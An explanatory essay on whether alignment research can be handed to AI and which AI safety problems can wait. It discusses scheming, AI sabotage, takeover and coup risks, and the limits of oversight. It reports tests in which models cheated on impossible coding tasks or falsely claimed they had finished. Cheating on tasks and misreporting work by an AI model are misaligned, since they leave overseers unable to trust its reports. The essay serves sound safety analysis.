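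The plan only needs the first AI to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so, while avoiding catastrophe in the meantime. Redwood Research describes such an AI as being in a "basin of good deference". An AI inside the basin would tend to produce better successors, while one just outside it would tend to produce worse ones. The idea extends an older one about corrigibility, that an AI sufficiently willing to accept correction would help people make it more willing.

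Some invented numbers illustrate why the starting point matters so much. Suppose the first AI handles 10% of important decisions badly. If each generation builds a successor with a tenth fewer flaws, the figure falls to about 3.5% after ten generations. If each successor has a tenth more flaws, it rises to about 26%. An AI that starts near the boundary between improvement and decline could go either way, and one good generation wouldn't show which.

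Redwood sets demanding conditions for an AI that people could hand over to:

- It must not be scheming or trying to seize power, and must remain open to correction by a chosen group of people or an institution that people run.
- It must do good work on questions that people can't check, and improve its successors' judgment as well as their abilities.
- It must cope with outside dangers, such as other companies' AI, hostile governments and terrorists, and gain more time for safety work where it can.
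- It must decide sensibly when to build something more capable.

Redwood thinks a reasonable target is an AI that matches the best human safety researchers in ability and judgment. The AI would also have to keep its good qualities through an enormous amount of work. Redwood imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working together for months, each at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do more than 12 years of human work in three months.

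Greenblatt and Stastny would hand alignment work over to an AI only slightly more capable than the work requires. More capable systems are more likely to scheme and are harder for people to oversee. An AI about as clever as a top expert would already work much faster than people, and it could later decide whether to build something cleverer.

Staying in the basin takes effort that a less careful competitor could spend on capabilities. Redwood calls the ratio of this effort to the effort spent on capabilities a tax. Suppose a company could reach the next major level of capability in two months if it did nothing else. With a tax of 50% it would take three months, so the company would need a month's lead over a rival that put no effort into safety. If safety took ten times as much effort as capabilities, it would need a lead of 20 months. Redwood considers both a negligible tax and a tenfold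 one possible, but expects the tax to become small eventually. The AI might also reduce the lead the company needs, for example by helping to arrange an agreement with the rival.

Redwood estimates that, given a good start and a lead of about a month, the AI would have a more than 90% chance of managing these risks, though it puts a question mark after the figure. This estimate leaves out the chance of a bad start. If people had a 60% chance of starting well, and every bad start ended in disaster, the overall chance of success would be about 54%. Most of Redwood's discussion also assumes that somebody has already made sure the AI isn't scheming. Greenblatt and Stastny write that a rushed handover "poses huge risks" and that they would much prefer more time.

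They also admit they do not know whether the basin exists, though they feel fairly confident that something like it does. They worry more that it could be very hard to reach. If there is no basin, people could still leave other tasks to AI, but they could not count on each generation to keep the next one safe. They would need another long-term arrangement, such as a pause of several decades while humans do the research. Nobody has observed a series of AI systems improving one another's judgment without human help, so the 90% is an informed guess.

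### Why capability may come first

The main objection to both plans is that researchers can easily measure progress in capability, but not in alignment. A company that wants a model to program better can train it, run a test and keep the changes that raise the score. If an idea fails, the company loses some time and money. The equivalent test of alignment would be to give a very powerful AI a real opportunity to do serious harm and see whether it does. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify".

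Researchers measure a proxy, such as honesty in a staged conversation, and judge what it implies about the case they care about. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could lead people to use a dangerous AI even if every system doing the research is trying to help. They set aside the possibility that AI sabotages the work and concentrate on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge wrongly.

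Science has often recovered from bad judgment. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Their mistake did no great harm, but if people wrongly concluded that a new AI was safe, it could do irreversible harm before anyone could discover the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than people's, because training an AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose a body of human research contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They miss 19. If AI research of the same size contains 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, they miss 37. The AI has made fewer than half as many errors, but nearly twice as many go unnoticed. These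 figures are invented, but current models do hide some of their failures. In tests cited by Bowkis and colleagues, developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and 29% of the time GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

People can also reach a wrong conclusion when every paper is sound. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, then read ten reassuring papers, each with results that are twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model would look just as reassuring as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers with the same assumption would barely lower it. Because copies of one AI have the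 same training, they are likely to share assumptions, so AI could produce a lot of research without making people much safer.

The objection is also about timing. Suppose AI makes capability research 30 times as fast but only doubles the speed of the alignment research that matters most. In three months, companies would make seven and a half years of progress on capability and six months on alignment. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of one plan for a handover, acknowledges that if the handover requires conceptual research and AI is comparatively bad at it, AI could speed up capability research enormously before a handover is possible. Griffin concludes that if the difference in feedback persists as AI improves itself, automated alignment could fail even though the problem was solvable.

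### Could alignment research keep up?

Carlsmith accepts much of this. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he called it "very possible" that capability research is inherently easier to automate, and said he was very worried that the least cautious companies would push ahead. He expects laws and norms to be important in holding them back.

But he doesn't think the gap has to be as large as the objection implies. Capability research also involves judging which experiments to run and what they mean, so AI that misleads its reviewers would slow that research too. Companies will also want to solve the problem for drug research and business strategy, and alignment researchers could use the same solutions. Customers already pay for some of the qualities alignment researchers want. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that a business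 using AI needs it to tell everyone the truth, even when they don't want to hear it.

This reply covers only part of the problem. Redwood expects commercial pressure to motivate a reasonable share of the work, but sees little short-term reward for good judgment on questions whose answers come late or never. A scheming AI can also look as good to a customer as one that doesn't scheme. Carlsmith adds that companies might automate AI research first and turn to biology and other sciences only late in an intelligence explosion, when too little time remains to use what they learn.

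Experimental alignment research has some advantages over other sciences. Neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain, while alignment researchers can copy a model, change it and inspect every number it computes. Their experiments run at the speed of computers and sometimes need less computing power than capability research. The speed advantage shrinks when the behaviour of interest takes days to appear. Chen and colleagues propose training an AI to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers spend their long runs on the most promising ones. They did not test whether the improvements from their August experiment would last through extensive further training on other tasks, as improvements to a commercial model would have to.

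Carlsmith also answers the claim that nobody can learn about the dangerous case without trying it. He argues that experience in one situation can support a prediction about another. For example, he can be confident that an acquaintance wouldn't stab him with a butcher's knife without having handed the man one to find out. However, we know a lot about people with knives, and nobody has dealt with an AI much more capable than people. Herd thinks good behaviour in chatbots and other limited roles is very little evidence about far more independent and capable AI. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful about building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, but said in January that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman.

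Redwood argues that human experts also disagree about conceptual questions in AI risk, so their disagreements count against a handover to AI only if there is an alternative that doesn't rely on such experts. Greenblatt and Stastny think AI with the judgment of any of several prominent researchers, who disagree with one another a great deal, would probably be good enough. Bad choices might make the work five times slower without making it fail. This is a fair reply to anyone who would leave the work to today's experts, but it is less convincing if AI makes mistakes that no human expert would make, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

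Many AI systems could also check each other. Joshua Clymer, discussing *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), imagines a varied population of AI systems that all imitate one researcher but fail in slightly different ways, so that they could notice and fix one another's faults. This requires their faults to differ, which is hard to achieve when the systems share training data.

The replies make it plausible that AI can speed up a large part of alignment research and that the rest will be slow, conceptual and dependent on people, but none of them shows that the research will keep pace. The difference in speed matters less the more time there is between human-level AI and much more capable AI. One of the people behind *AI 2040 Plan A* conceded that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. That plan relies on many people having years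 to work on the problem with AI of roughly human ability, which is far longer than Redwood's month.

### What has to come before a handover

People can leave most of the detailed work of aligning superintelligence to later AI. They don't know what such a system will look like, and a trustworthy AI with human-level research ability would be better placed to find out. They can also leave AI to look for better ways to train against known failures that can be tested for. Looking for inputs that make a model misbehave is easier to automate than working out which threats to worry about, according to an earlier analysis that *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* draws on. AI could later work out how ideas such as "manipulation" apply to systems far more capable than people, asking people for advice as it goes. Even setting up AI to do the research can be premature. Carlsmith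 warns that people might waste precious time on something the next model would make much easier.

People can't leave it to the first AIs that do research to provide the evidence about themselves. Before handing over the work, people need good reason to think that these systems aren't scheming, that they admit uncertainty, and that they work carefully when nobody can check the results. People also need to know which dangers to test for. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* expresses doubt that they can build the last human contribution well without understanding those dangers. In 2026, alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public test of whether a model was aligned enough to do safety research by itself, and of no agreement on what would be good enough.

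The tests will take time. Redwood suggests trial projects lasting up to a fifth as long as the period for which people would rely on the AI. If that period were three months, the trial could last about 18 days, in which AI working at 50 times human speed could do about two and a half years of human work. But people might need months or years to judge a long conceptual project. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the testing to be "a huge mess" if companies have only a few months to do it all, and much easier if they have a few years. AI could help with some of the testing, but people can't leave the deciding judgments to the system they are testing.

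Competent AI could also be made to answer to the wrong people or institution, and Redwood leaves open which ones it should answer to. A company might ignore its AI's advice to slow down, or train the AI to keep quiet about the company's recklessness. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that automated alignment depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, because they assume that more capable AI will by itself make alignment research more productive. A body that can stop a handover, with staff who understand the tests, has to exist before the handover.

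If AI lacks only one of the necessary skills, people can keep that part of the job for a while. They might hand over experiments but still make the strategic decisions themselves. This would be slower, and a company under pressure from a rival may be unwilling to wait. Greenblatt and Stastny write that if little enough time is left, it could make sense to hand over the work as a last resort, even to AI that is probably scheming. A company that puts off preparing for the handover could therefore end up giving the work to a system it has good reason to distrust.

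## Which AI safety problems can be left for later?

People have to finish some alignment work before they hand research over to AI, but they can leave much of the rest to the AI. Most other AI safety problems also include some work that has to come first and some that can wait, though how much can wait varies by problem. For example, nobody has to decide this decade who will own distant galaxies, but governments are already arguing about whether a company may sell what it mines in space.

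### A presumption in favour of waiting

*Which questions can't we punt?* presumes that questions about the later stages of AI can wait unless there is an active reason to work on one now. It isn't enough that the subject is important and few people work on it. An active reason could be that the problem might arise early, that people are about to make a choice they can't easily reverse, or that an answer would make AI useful for strategy research sooner. Finding out when a problem will arise is nearly always timely.

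The boundary between early and late comes soon after capacity for strategy research has grown a hundredfold, which Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author guess will take five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. The width of that range matters a great deal. If it has an 80% chance of containing the right date, a smooth curve through those figures gives a decision three years away roughly a 70% chance of coming before the boundary, compared with about 30% for a decision eight years away and 10% for one 15 years away. By Ord's arithmetic, work on the eight-year decision keeps about 31% of its value. That is a heavy discount, but it leaves many questions worth working on now. Early work keeps less of its value if AI itself causes the problem, because slow progress in AI would probably delay both the problem and the help.

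Any such rule will also miss some urgent questions. Suppose there are 100 late-stage questions, of which ten need work now. Researchers recognise seven of those ten and wrongly judge nine of the other 90 to be urgent. Almost half of the 16 questions they select are urgent, compared with a tenth if they chose at random. But three urgent questions get no attention, and they are probably the ones whose urgency is hardest to see.

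MacAskill and Moorhouse look instead for problems that can't wait. They also use a later boundary, the arrival of superintelligence that can help. The other boundary, a hundredfold growth in strategy research, will come first unless AI improves very abruptly. If that growth comes in 2031 and superintelligence in 2033, an attempted coup in 2032 is an early problem by their boundary and a late one by the other. Some of the apparent disagreement is therefore only about which problems to call early.

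### Ten problems compared

In this table, "AI help" means enough AI labour to increase strategy research a hundredfold. The answers are rough judgments, and people dispute several of them.

| Problem | Does it arrive before AI help? | Does a window close first? | Would later work swamp early work? | Will anyone do it later? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment before superintelligence | Yes | Yes, because each model helps build the next | For known, testable failures | Yes, but perhaps too little | No |
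| Detailed plans for aligning superintelligence | Probably not | Only if AI improves abruptly | Mostly | Yes, if earlier AI is trustworthy | Mostly |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | Quite possibly | Yes, because defences take years to build | Not for physical defences | Partly | No |
| Seizure of power | Possibly | Yes, once someone is close to power | For technical details | Those in power may prevent it | Only the details |
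| Intended character of AI systems | Yes | Partly | For questions about ultimate values | Yes, companies revise it often | Only the ultimate values |
| AI welfare | Nobody knows | Possibly, through law and business habits | For most detailed questions | Doubtful | In part |
| Legal regimes for superintelligent agents | No | Rarely | Mostly | Probably | Yes |
| Deals with AI systems | Disputed | Possibly, because trust takes time | For detailed terms | Probably | Mostly |
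| Space governance | Mining may, settling other stars won't | Possibly | For dividing up star systems | Doubtful | In part |
| Advanced nanotechnology | Probably not | None known | Mostly | Probably | Yes, with one exception |

### Misalignment and biological weapons

An AI does not have to be superintelligent to sabotage research or break into other computers. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author point out that arguments about misalignment often focus on superintelligence, and they want a clearer picture of the danger from earlier systems. One of their worries is that these systems will give researchers large amounts of plausible but poor work instead of helping them. People can't leave this problem to later AI, because the earlier systems would cause it.

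It is harder to say when AI will make biological weapons much more dangerous. *Which questions can't we punt?* leaves open whether this will happen before the boundary. AI companies have acted as though it might. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

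Work on some defences has to start early, even if the danger comes late. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend installing lamps indoors that kill germs with far-ultraviolet light, stockpiling protective equipment, and building systems to identify and track new pathogens. They write that without very substantial preparations, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth.

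Later AI might design a better mask in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make it. Suppose a country of 60 million people wants two reusable masks for each person and can produce four million a month, so production takes 30 months. If a better design arrives after 20 months, the country can use it for the last 40 million masks. The 80 million already made still work, so the later research doesn't make the early effort redundant.

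Choosing a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has made yet is much more suitable to leave for later. Researchers would have to guess the pathogen now, and AI could make vaccine design much faster.

### Seizure of power

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author think it may be important to guard against coups in the near term and to build coalitions to guard against later ones. They see relatively little reason to work directly on coups that only strong AI would make possible.

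Strong AI would make coups less dependent on human support. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon them. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to take control of the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of drones and robots that obeyed one person would remove this protection, even if no laws changed. A company at the technological frontier might even be able to build such an army from scratch.

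MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a human seizure of power to become possible before an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to take over alone. If they are right, the danger of a human seizure of power may come well before superintelligence.

The two positions are closer than they look. *Which questions can't we punt?* lists among its priorities working out which checks and balances society depends on and how AI might weaken them. It adds that people can't wait to find out which ones stop working. Soldiers' ability to refuse an order is one of these checks.

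A legislature could decide now that no military AI may help overturn an election, and that every military AI must keep a record of its orders that other branches of government can inspect. Engineers could work out how to verify that a million drones obey this rule later, once the drones exist. The early rule would have gaps, and it might give people false confidence if nobody could enforce it. But a later government could strengthen an existing rule, whereas a leader who already commanded a loyal automated army would have no reason to accept a new one. Assuming that someone will do this work later is unusually unwise here, because the people best placed to do it would be the ones it was meant to restrain.

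### The intended character of AI systems

AI companies write documents that set out how their models should behave, including what to do when two principles conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the president's orders. If the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the AI be before it refuses?

People need to work out how an AI in a government office should respond to orders it judges unconstitutional before they install it, because advice that arrives in 2033 can't help with an order given in 2028. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the AI receives 1,000 orders, one of which is unconstitutional. It recognises 90% of unconstitutional orders and wrongly objects to 1% of lawful ones. It will object to about 11 orders, and any given objection has only about an 8% chance of being right. If it refused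 every order it judged unconstitutional, it would mostly block lawful ones. It might do better to delay those orders and refer them to a court.

Few people dispute that this work should start early. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author also ask how near-term systems should behave and who can influence this. It is less certain how long early choices will last. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that standards set now could carry over to superintelligent advisers. But Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution, its main document on how Claude should behave, in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its equivalent several times since publishing it in 2024. Companies that rewrite their rules this often can drop a good rule as easily as they can correct a mistake.

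An expectation that companies publish such rules, and let outsiders check that models follow them, might last longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could also help with treaties, because a country that knew how a rival's AI would behave could better judge how threatening that AI was. Deciding which values a superintelligence should ultimately pursue can wait much longer, provided earlier systems let people change their minds.

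### Plans for a world with superintelligence

A lot of writing on superintelligence imagines it arriving in a world much like today's. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author would postpone much of this work, along with plans for agents whose intelligence increases without limit. They generally assume that AI progress is somewhat continuous, with smaller changes coming before larger ones of the same kind. If so, the people who have to align a superintelligence will already have seen systems only slightly less capable.

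They accept that work aimed directly at superintelligence could be reasonable on some other views. The clearest example is the view that AI will go from its present level to superintelligence within weeks, which would leave no period in which AI could help with the work. By Ord's reckoning, someone who gives this a 10% chance should value a year of detailed planning at about a tenth of what it would be worth if no AI help were coming. Developing better concepts for thinking about alignment is worth doing now on either view.

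The same paper suggests postponing the design of legal systems in which people and superintelligent agents could live together. Nobody knows whether people will live alongside such agents, or whether familiar kinds of law will matter if they do. Lawyers with AI assistance and some experience of those agents would find the work much easier.

Laws for today's AI agents are harder to leave for later, because early rules can last. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask who should be liable for the harm an agent causes, how to trace an agent's actions to its user, and whether a country should have to hand over an agent that crosses its border after going wrong. Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, still shapes the internet, though Congress passed it eight years before Facebook existed. A rule about who pays when an AI agent takes money from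 the wrong bank account could last as long and become the starting point for the law on far more capable agents.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give advanced nanotechnology as an example of a problem that can mostly wait. They mean machines that build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. These machines could produce medicines and computer chips, but also new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to come late in the period of rapid technological change, after AI is very capable. They would still like a few people to know the subject well, because it could affect other problems.

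The exception is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "mirrored" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Human immune systems might barely recognise them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say atomic precision could make these bacteria possible, but biologists might also create them with more ordinary methods. In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating such bacteria, which they thought were at least a decade away. Scientists lose little by agreeing not to make them while nobody can, and the agreement doesn't require a general policy on nanotechnology.

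### Deals with AI systems

Some researchers want to offer AI systems something they value, such as computing time or a promise not to delete them, in exchange for honesty or cooperation. An AI that could get part of what it wanted this way would have less reason to deceive people or try to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument for letting AI systems hold property and make contracts, though they warn that giving AI more freedom could also make a takeover easier.

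Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author do not expect deals that matter for safety to come up in the early period, and they would postpone detailed questions such as which goals would lead a misaligned AI to prefer a deal to sabotage. They would still investigate whether AI will be able to make deals before people want to make them.

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic described experiments in which they offered a Claude model compensation for revealing that it objected to its training, and it sometimes accepted. This is a little evidence that simple deals may be possible some years before the boundary, though it doesn't show that the model understood the bargain as a person would, and nothing important depended on the answer.

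Trust is probably the part of the problem that needs work soonest. Researchers routinely test models by telling them that a staged situation is real, and an AI that has read about this has good reason to doubt any offer. A company that wants later systems to believe its promises would have to make a few and keep them, and no later tool can quickly produce a five-year record of kept promises. The exact terms of a bargain can be worked out later, once there is an AI to bargain with.

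### AI welfare

People do not know what makes a being conscious, so companies may build huge numbers of AI systems without knowing whether those systems can suffer. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author would first study when such systems might appear, which early decisions would be hard to reverse, and what the public is likely to believe. They would postpone questions such as exactly how a company should respond when a model reports distress, provided that there will be no large population of AI systems with morally important interests in the very near future.

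MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on laws and rights for AI systems to begin now. They expect companies to face opposing pressures, because customers will want companions and assistants that seem to have feelings, while developers will find it convenient to train models to deny having any, whether or not they do. If a model has learned to give the convenient answer, its reports about itself are very weak evidence. Researchers can't recover the reports it would have given without that training unless someone has kept an earlier version of the model.

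They compare the possible outcome to factory farming. Breeders have made chickens grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s, and farms now slaughter more than 70 billion a year. Most of the industry developed before many people thought about the welfare of its animals, and it has had a financial reason to resist change. A business that depended on billions of AI workers could resist change for the same reason.

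Acting too early could also do lasting damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if every running copy of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. If people later concluded that these systems felt nothing, they would need the systems' votes to change the law.

#### What companies and governments have done

Some companies have acted on AI welfare without waiting for a theory of consciousness. Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. In August it allowed two Claude models to end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Claude's constitution of January 2026 treats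 the model's moral status as an open question. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in August 2025 that companies should instead avoid building AI that seems conscious.

Keeping a model's weights shows how a cheap early step can make the rest of a problem easier to defer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. At $25 per terabyte a month, storing it costs $600 a year. If later researchers conclude that people owed the model something, they will still have the model, whereas deleting it would have been permanent. If they conclude that it felt nothing, the company will have lost very little.

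Governments have begun to set precedents too. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. So MacAskill and Moorhouse were right that lawmakers would act before the philosophical questions were settled. But an ordinary majority can repeal a state law, which makes these precedents much weaker than a treaty or a constitution. They would become harder to change if large companies came to depend on them.

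Splitting the problem this way settles most of the practical dispute. Both sides support research on timing and on decisions that are hard to reverse, and neither wants to grant as many rights as possible now. They differ more on how much legal design to do in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like people to work out which rights would be desirable, such as a right to leave one's circumstances permanently, with a ban on restarting copies that had objected to being restarted. Much of that detail depends on what future systems are like, so it seems reasonable to sketch it now and leave the rest until much later.

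The split does not help with harm that may already be happening. If current models can suffer, finding out in 2031 would be too late to prevent suffering in earlier conversations, even if nobody has locked anything in, and keeping the weights would not undo it. How much this matters depends on how likely someone thinks it is that current models can suffer, and estimates vary widely.

### Space governance

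*Which questions can't we punt?* places the division of galaxies firmly among the problems that can be left for later, though it finds some value in developing concepts, building coalitions and finding out what might happen in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse considered opportunities in space law unusually pressing because they expected major new agreements by about 2027.

They relied mainly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. They also cited the *UNISPACE IV Non Paper*, in which the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) made the case for a large conference in 2027. UNOOSA called that year pivotal because the UN's work on space resources, activities on the Moon and the long-term sustainability of space would come together then. The last full conference of this kind was in 1999.

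However, a conference does not mean that a treaty will soon follow. The three earlier conferences led to decisions and recommendations. Countries negotiated all five UN space treaties, the last in 1979, through the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space.

#### The conference planned for 2027

The conference may also not take place in 2027. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* proposed holding it from 12 to 23 July that year to discuss topics including space traffic, debris, space resources and coordination on the Moon. According to UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Draft Report Language* (2025), the committee was still considering the proposal in June 2025 and funding was uncertain.

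Martinez (2026) reports in *COPUOS at a turning point* that a year later, many countries supported a conference in 2027 but the committee still could not reach consensus. Austria offered a large contribution as host, but this would have left a shortfall. The chair then proposed to settle the conference's aims, dates, venue and finances by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a country objects before a deadline. The result would then go to the General Assembly, according to the United Nations transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026).

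The committee has 110 member states and decides everything by consensus. In 2026 its members could not agree on the phrase "developing countries", which the United States rejected and China wanted to keep. Martinez adds that they did not adopt the report of their meeting, so they left Vienna without an agreed agenda for 2027. The UN's cash shortage had already shortened the session by a day.

Countries are therefore much less likely to settle the rules for space at a UN conference in 2027 than they seemed in March 2025. This weakens one of the main reasons for hurrying. A ban on sending probes to other stars might still take this committee a very long time, which could be a reason to start early. But in 1966, when the committee had 28 members, the Outer Space Treaty went from the first American and Soviet drafts to approval by the General Assembly in about six months. If the strongest countries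 badly want a ban, they may get one quickly.

#### Rules that countries are making elsewhere

Precedents can also form outside the UN. The United States already lets its companies own what they extract in space. More than 50 countries have signed the US-led Artemis Accords, non-binding principles which state that extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim. The National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025) describes a continuing dispute in the UN committee over whether national laws permitting commercial extraction break the Outer Space Treaty. If companies mine and sell material under those laws for ten years and nobody stops them, the practice may settle the dispute without a conference.

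Mining has the earliest deadline, a ban on interstellar probes has a later one, and the division of star systems has the latest. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the world is not yet ready to seriously consider how to divide resources beyond the solar system. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author largely agree with them on that question.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make fairly modest proposals for the nearer questions. They think delegates might not object to a treaty clause on missions beyond the solar system, because hardly anyone in space law pays attention to the subject. That was a reasonable hope, but the committee may not accept even a harmless clause, since it can't agree on its own agenda.

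They also suggest restrictions on taking resources that would apply only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries could then agree now without being restricted until the problem was real. Before signing, though, they would need to settle details such as what counts as the space economy. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, valued it at $613 billion in 2024, about half a percent of world output, but most of that came from satellite services for people on Earth, such as navigation and broadcasting. Counting these services could trigger the restrictions before anyone had mined an asteroid, while counting only industry in space might delay them until one company had taken the best sites.

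The researcher with a year of funding could do useful work on that clause, because diplomats might need it within a few years and the work requires no knowledge of superintelligence. She would have much less reason to spend the year working out how to divide ten billion galaxies.

### Where people still disagree

People who split the problems this way can still disagree about how soon AI will be good at conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author think AI might automate strategy research that uses existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. If so, a philosopher's work on what kind of thing could have interests, or a lawyer's on what it means to control an AI, would stay useful after AI had overtaken people at most other strategy research. Someone who expects AI to improve at everything at the same pace has less reason to do this conceptual work early.

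People also differ about how long early decisions last. The Outer Space Treaty has survived for almost 60 years, while AI companies rewrite their models' rules within months. Most of the rules in dispute, such as liability for AI agents or ownership of lunar ice, fall between these two cases, and nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which early rules will last.

The choice of starting assumption matters most for these uncertain cases. When the evidence about a question's deadline is evenly balanced, someone who presumes that late-stage questions can wait will leave it alone, while someone looking for exceptions may work on it. If only one researcher is available for ten such questions, the presumption keeps her from spending years on work that AI would soon surpass, but with 50 researchers it would make sense for a few to ignore the presumption.

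The presumption also has some surprising exceptions. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author want people to begin work now on how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities could live together in a healthy way. The answer may not matter until long after the boundary, but they think finding it could require new theory and many steps that have to be done in order. An advocate of early work on space or AI welfare could make the same claim about many other questions, but would have to show for each that the steps really are that slow.

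## What is worth doing now if the detailed work is left for later?

A researcher who leaves the question of how to divide up galaxies to later people still has most of a year's funding to spend. She may be wrong about which danger will matter most or what form it will take, so she should prefer work that would be useful even if she is. Money, general skills, political influence and committed colleagues can be redirected to a different problem, but a detailed plan for one danger usually can't.

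### Course setting, self-improvement and growth

In 2014 Ord recommended all three for the early years. Course setting gains from an early start because an effort heading in the wrong direction wastes more labour the longer it continues. The waste can be small at first, since in a movement that grows by 20% a year for 20 years, the first five years contain only 4% of all the labour. But by year five the movement may have trained specialists, founded institutes and made promises to donors, all of which make it harder to redirect. People should ask whether they need specialists or generalists before they train many of either.

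Self-improvement keeps producing benefits for as long as someone can use it. Suppose a year of training would make the researcher 20% more productive. If the danger is 25 years away, she spends one year training and does the equivalent of 28.8 years' work in the other 24. If it is three years away, she does the equivalent of 2.4 years' work instead of three. She breaks even if it is six years away. Ord also counts anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement.

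A movement's growth compounds because new recruits can recruit others. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. He also found it "quite plausible" that early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. He gave no calculation for either figure, but at 20% growth a year, one hour becomes a hundred in about 25 years, roughly how far away he then thought most of the risk from AI was. It becomes ten in about 13 years, but only 1.7 in three years. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 10 to 24 years. Anyone who now expects transformative AI within a few years can't rely on Ord's multipliers.

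Compounding also stops once a movement has reached most of the people who are likely to join. Ord describes an organisation that could raise $10,000 a year before an improvement and $1 million a year after it. If it can grow no further, making the improvement a year earlier brings in a one-off $990,000, rather than a percentage gain that keeps growing. He suggests treating this kind of growth as self-improvement.

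### Why a field also needs real research

A commenter on Ord's essay thought a movement needed something to be built around, such as interesting research, because talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk rather than people who want to do research. The commenter also compared concrete work to agile software development, in which programmers try something small, see how it goes, then decide what to do next. For example, someone who tries to write one clause of a space treaty will learn things about treaties that she would not learn from ten years of planning.

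Ord had already accepted part of this, since he valued early research that gave a subject academic standing or helped with fundraising. The commenter also valued the research for its results, because somebody has to do the work eventually and a movement that keeps preparing may disband or lose interest before starting that work.

Growth can also damage the movement. Ord warned that very fast growth could change a movement's core values, lower the quality of its discussions or make it more likely to collapse. Suppose one movement grows by 30% a year with a 10% yearly chance of collapse, while another grows by 20% with a 2% chance. Their expected sizes increase at almost the same rate, 17% and 17.6% a year. But the slower movement has an 82% chance of surviving ten years, compared with 35% for the faster one.

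In 2026 a curator on the EA Forum featured the essay again and asked readers whether the past decade's resources had gone to the right things. An accompanying poll asked whether the community should have invested more in its own growth and less in research. One reader agreed slightly. He was reluctant to criticise what he saw as a marked success, but thought the community still had too little talent and power for the biggest problems and had several times drawn people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. Another admired the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages students at places like Harvard to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third reader based their answer mainly on the view that people who expect AI soon had too much influence over the discussion.

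These are the opinions of a few people about their own movement, and the evidence supports more than one answer. Transformer's figures imply that the number of people working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI grew by about 29% a year from 2018 to 2025. Ord hoped for double-digit growth like this, but the field was both recruiting and doing research, so we can't tell from the figure which attracted people. Companies adopted learning from human feedback more widely than any other early research, and it would have come later if its inventors had spent those years recruiting.

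### Getting ready for AI labour

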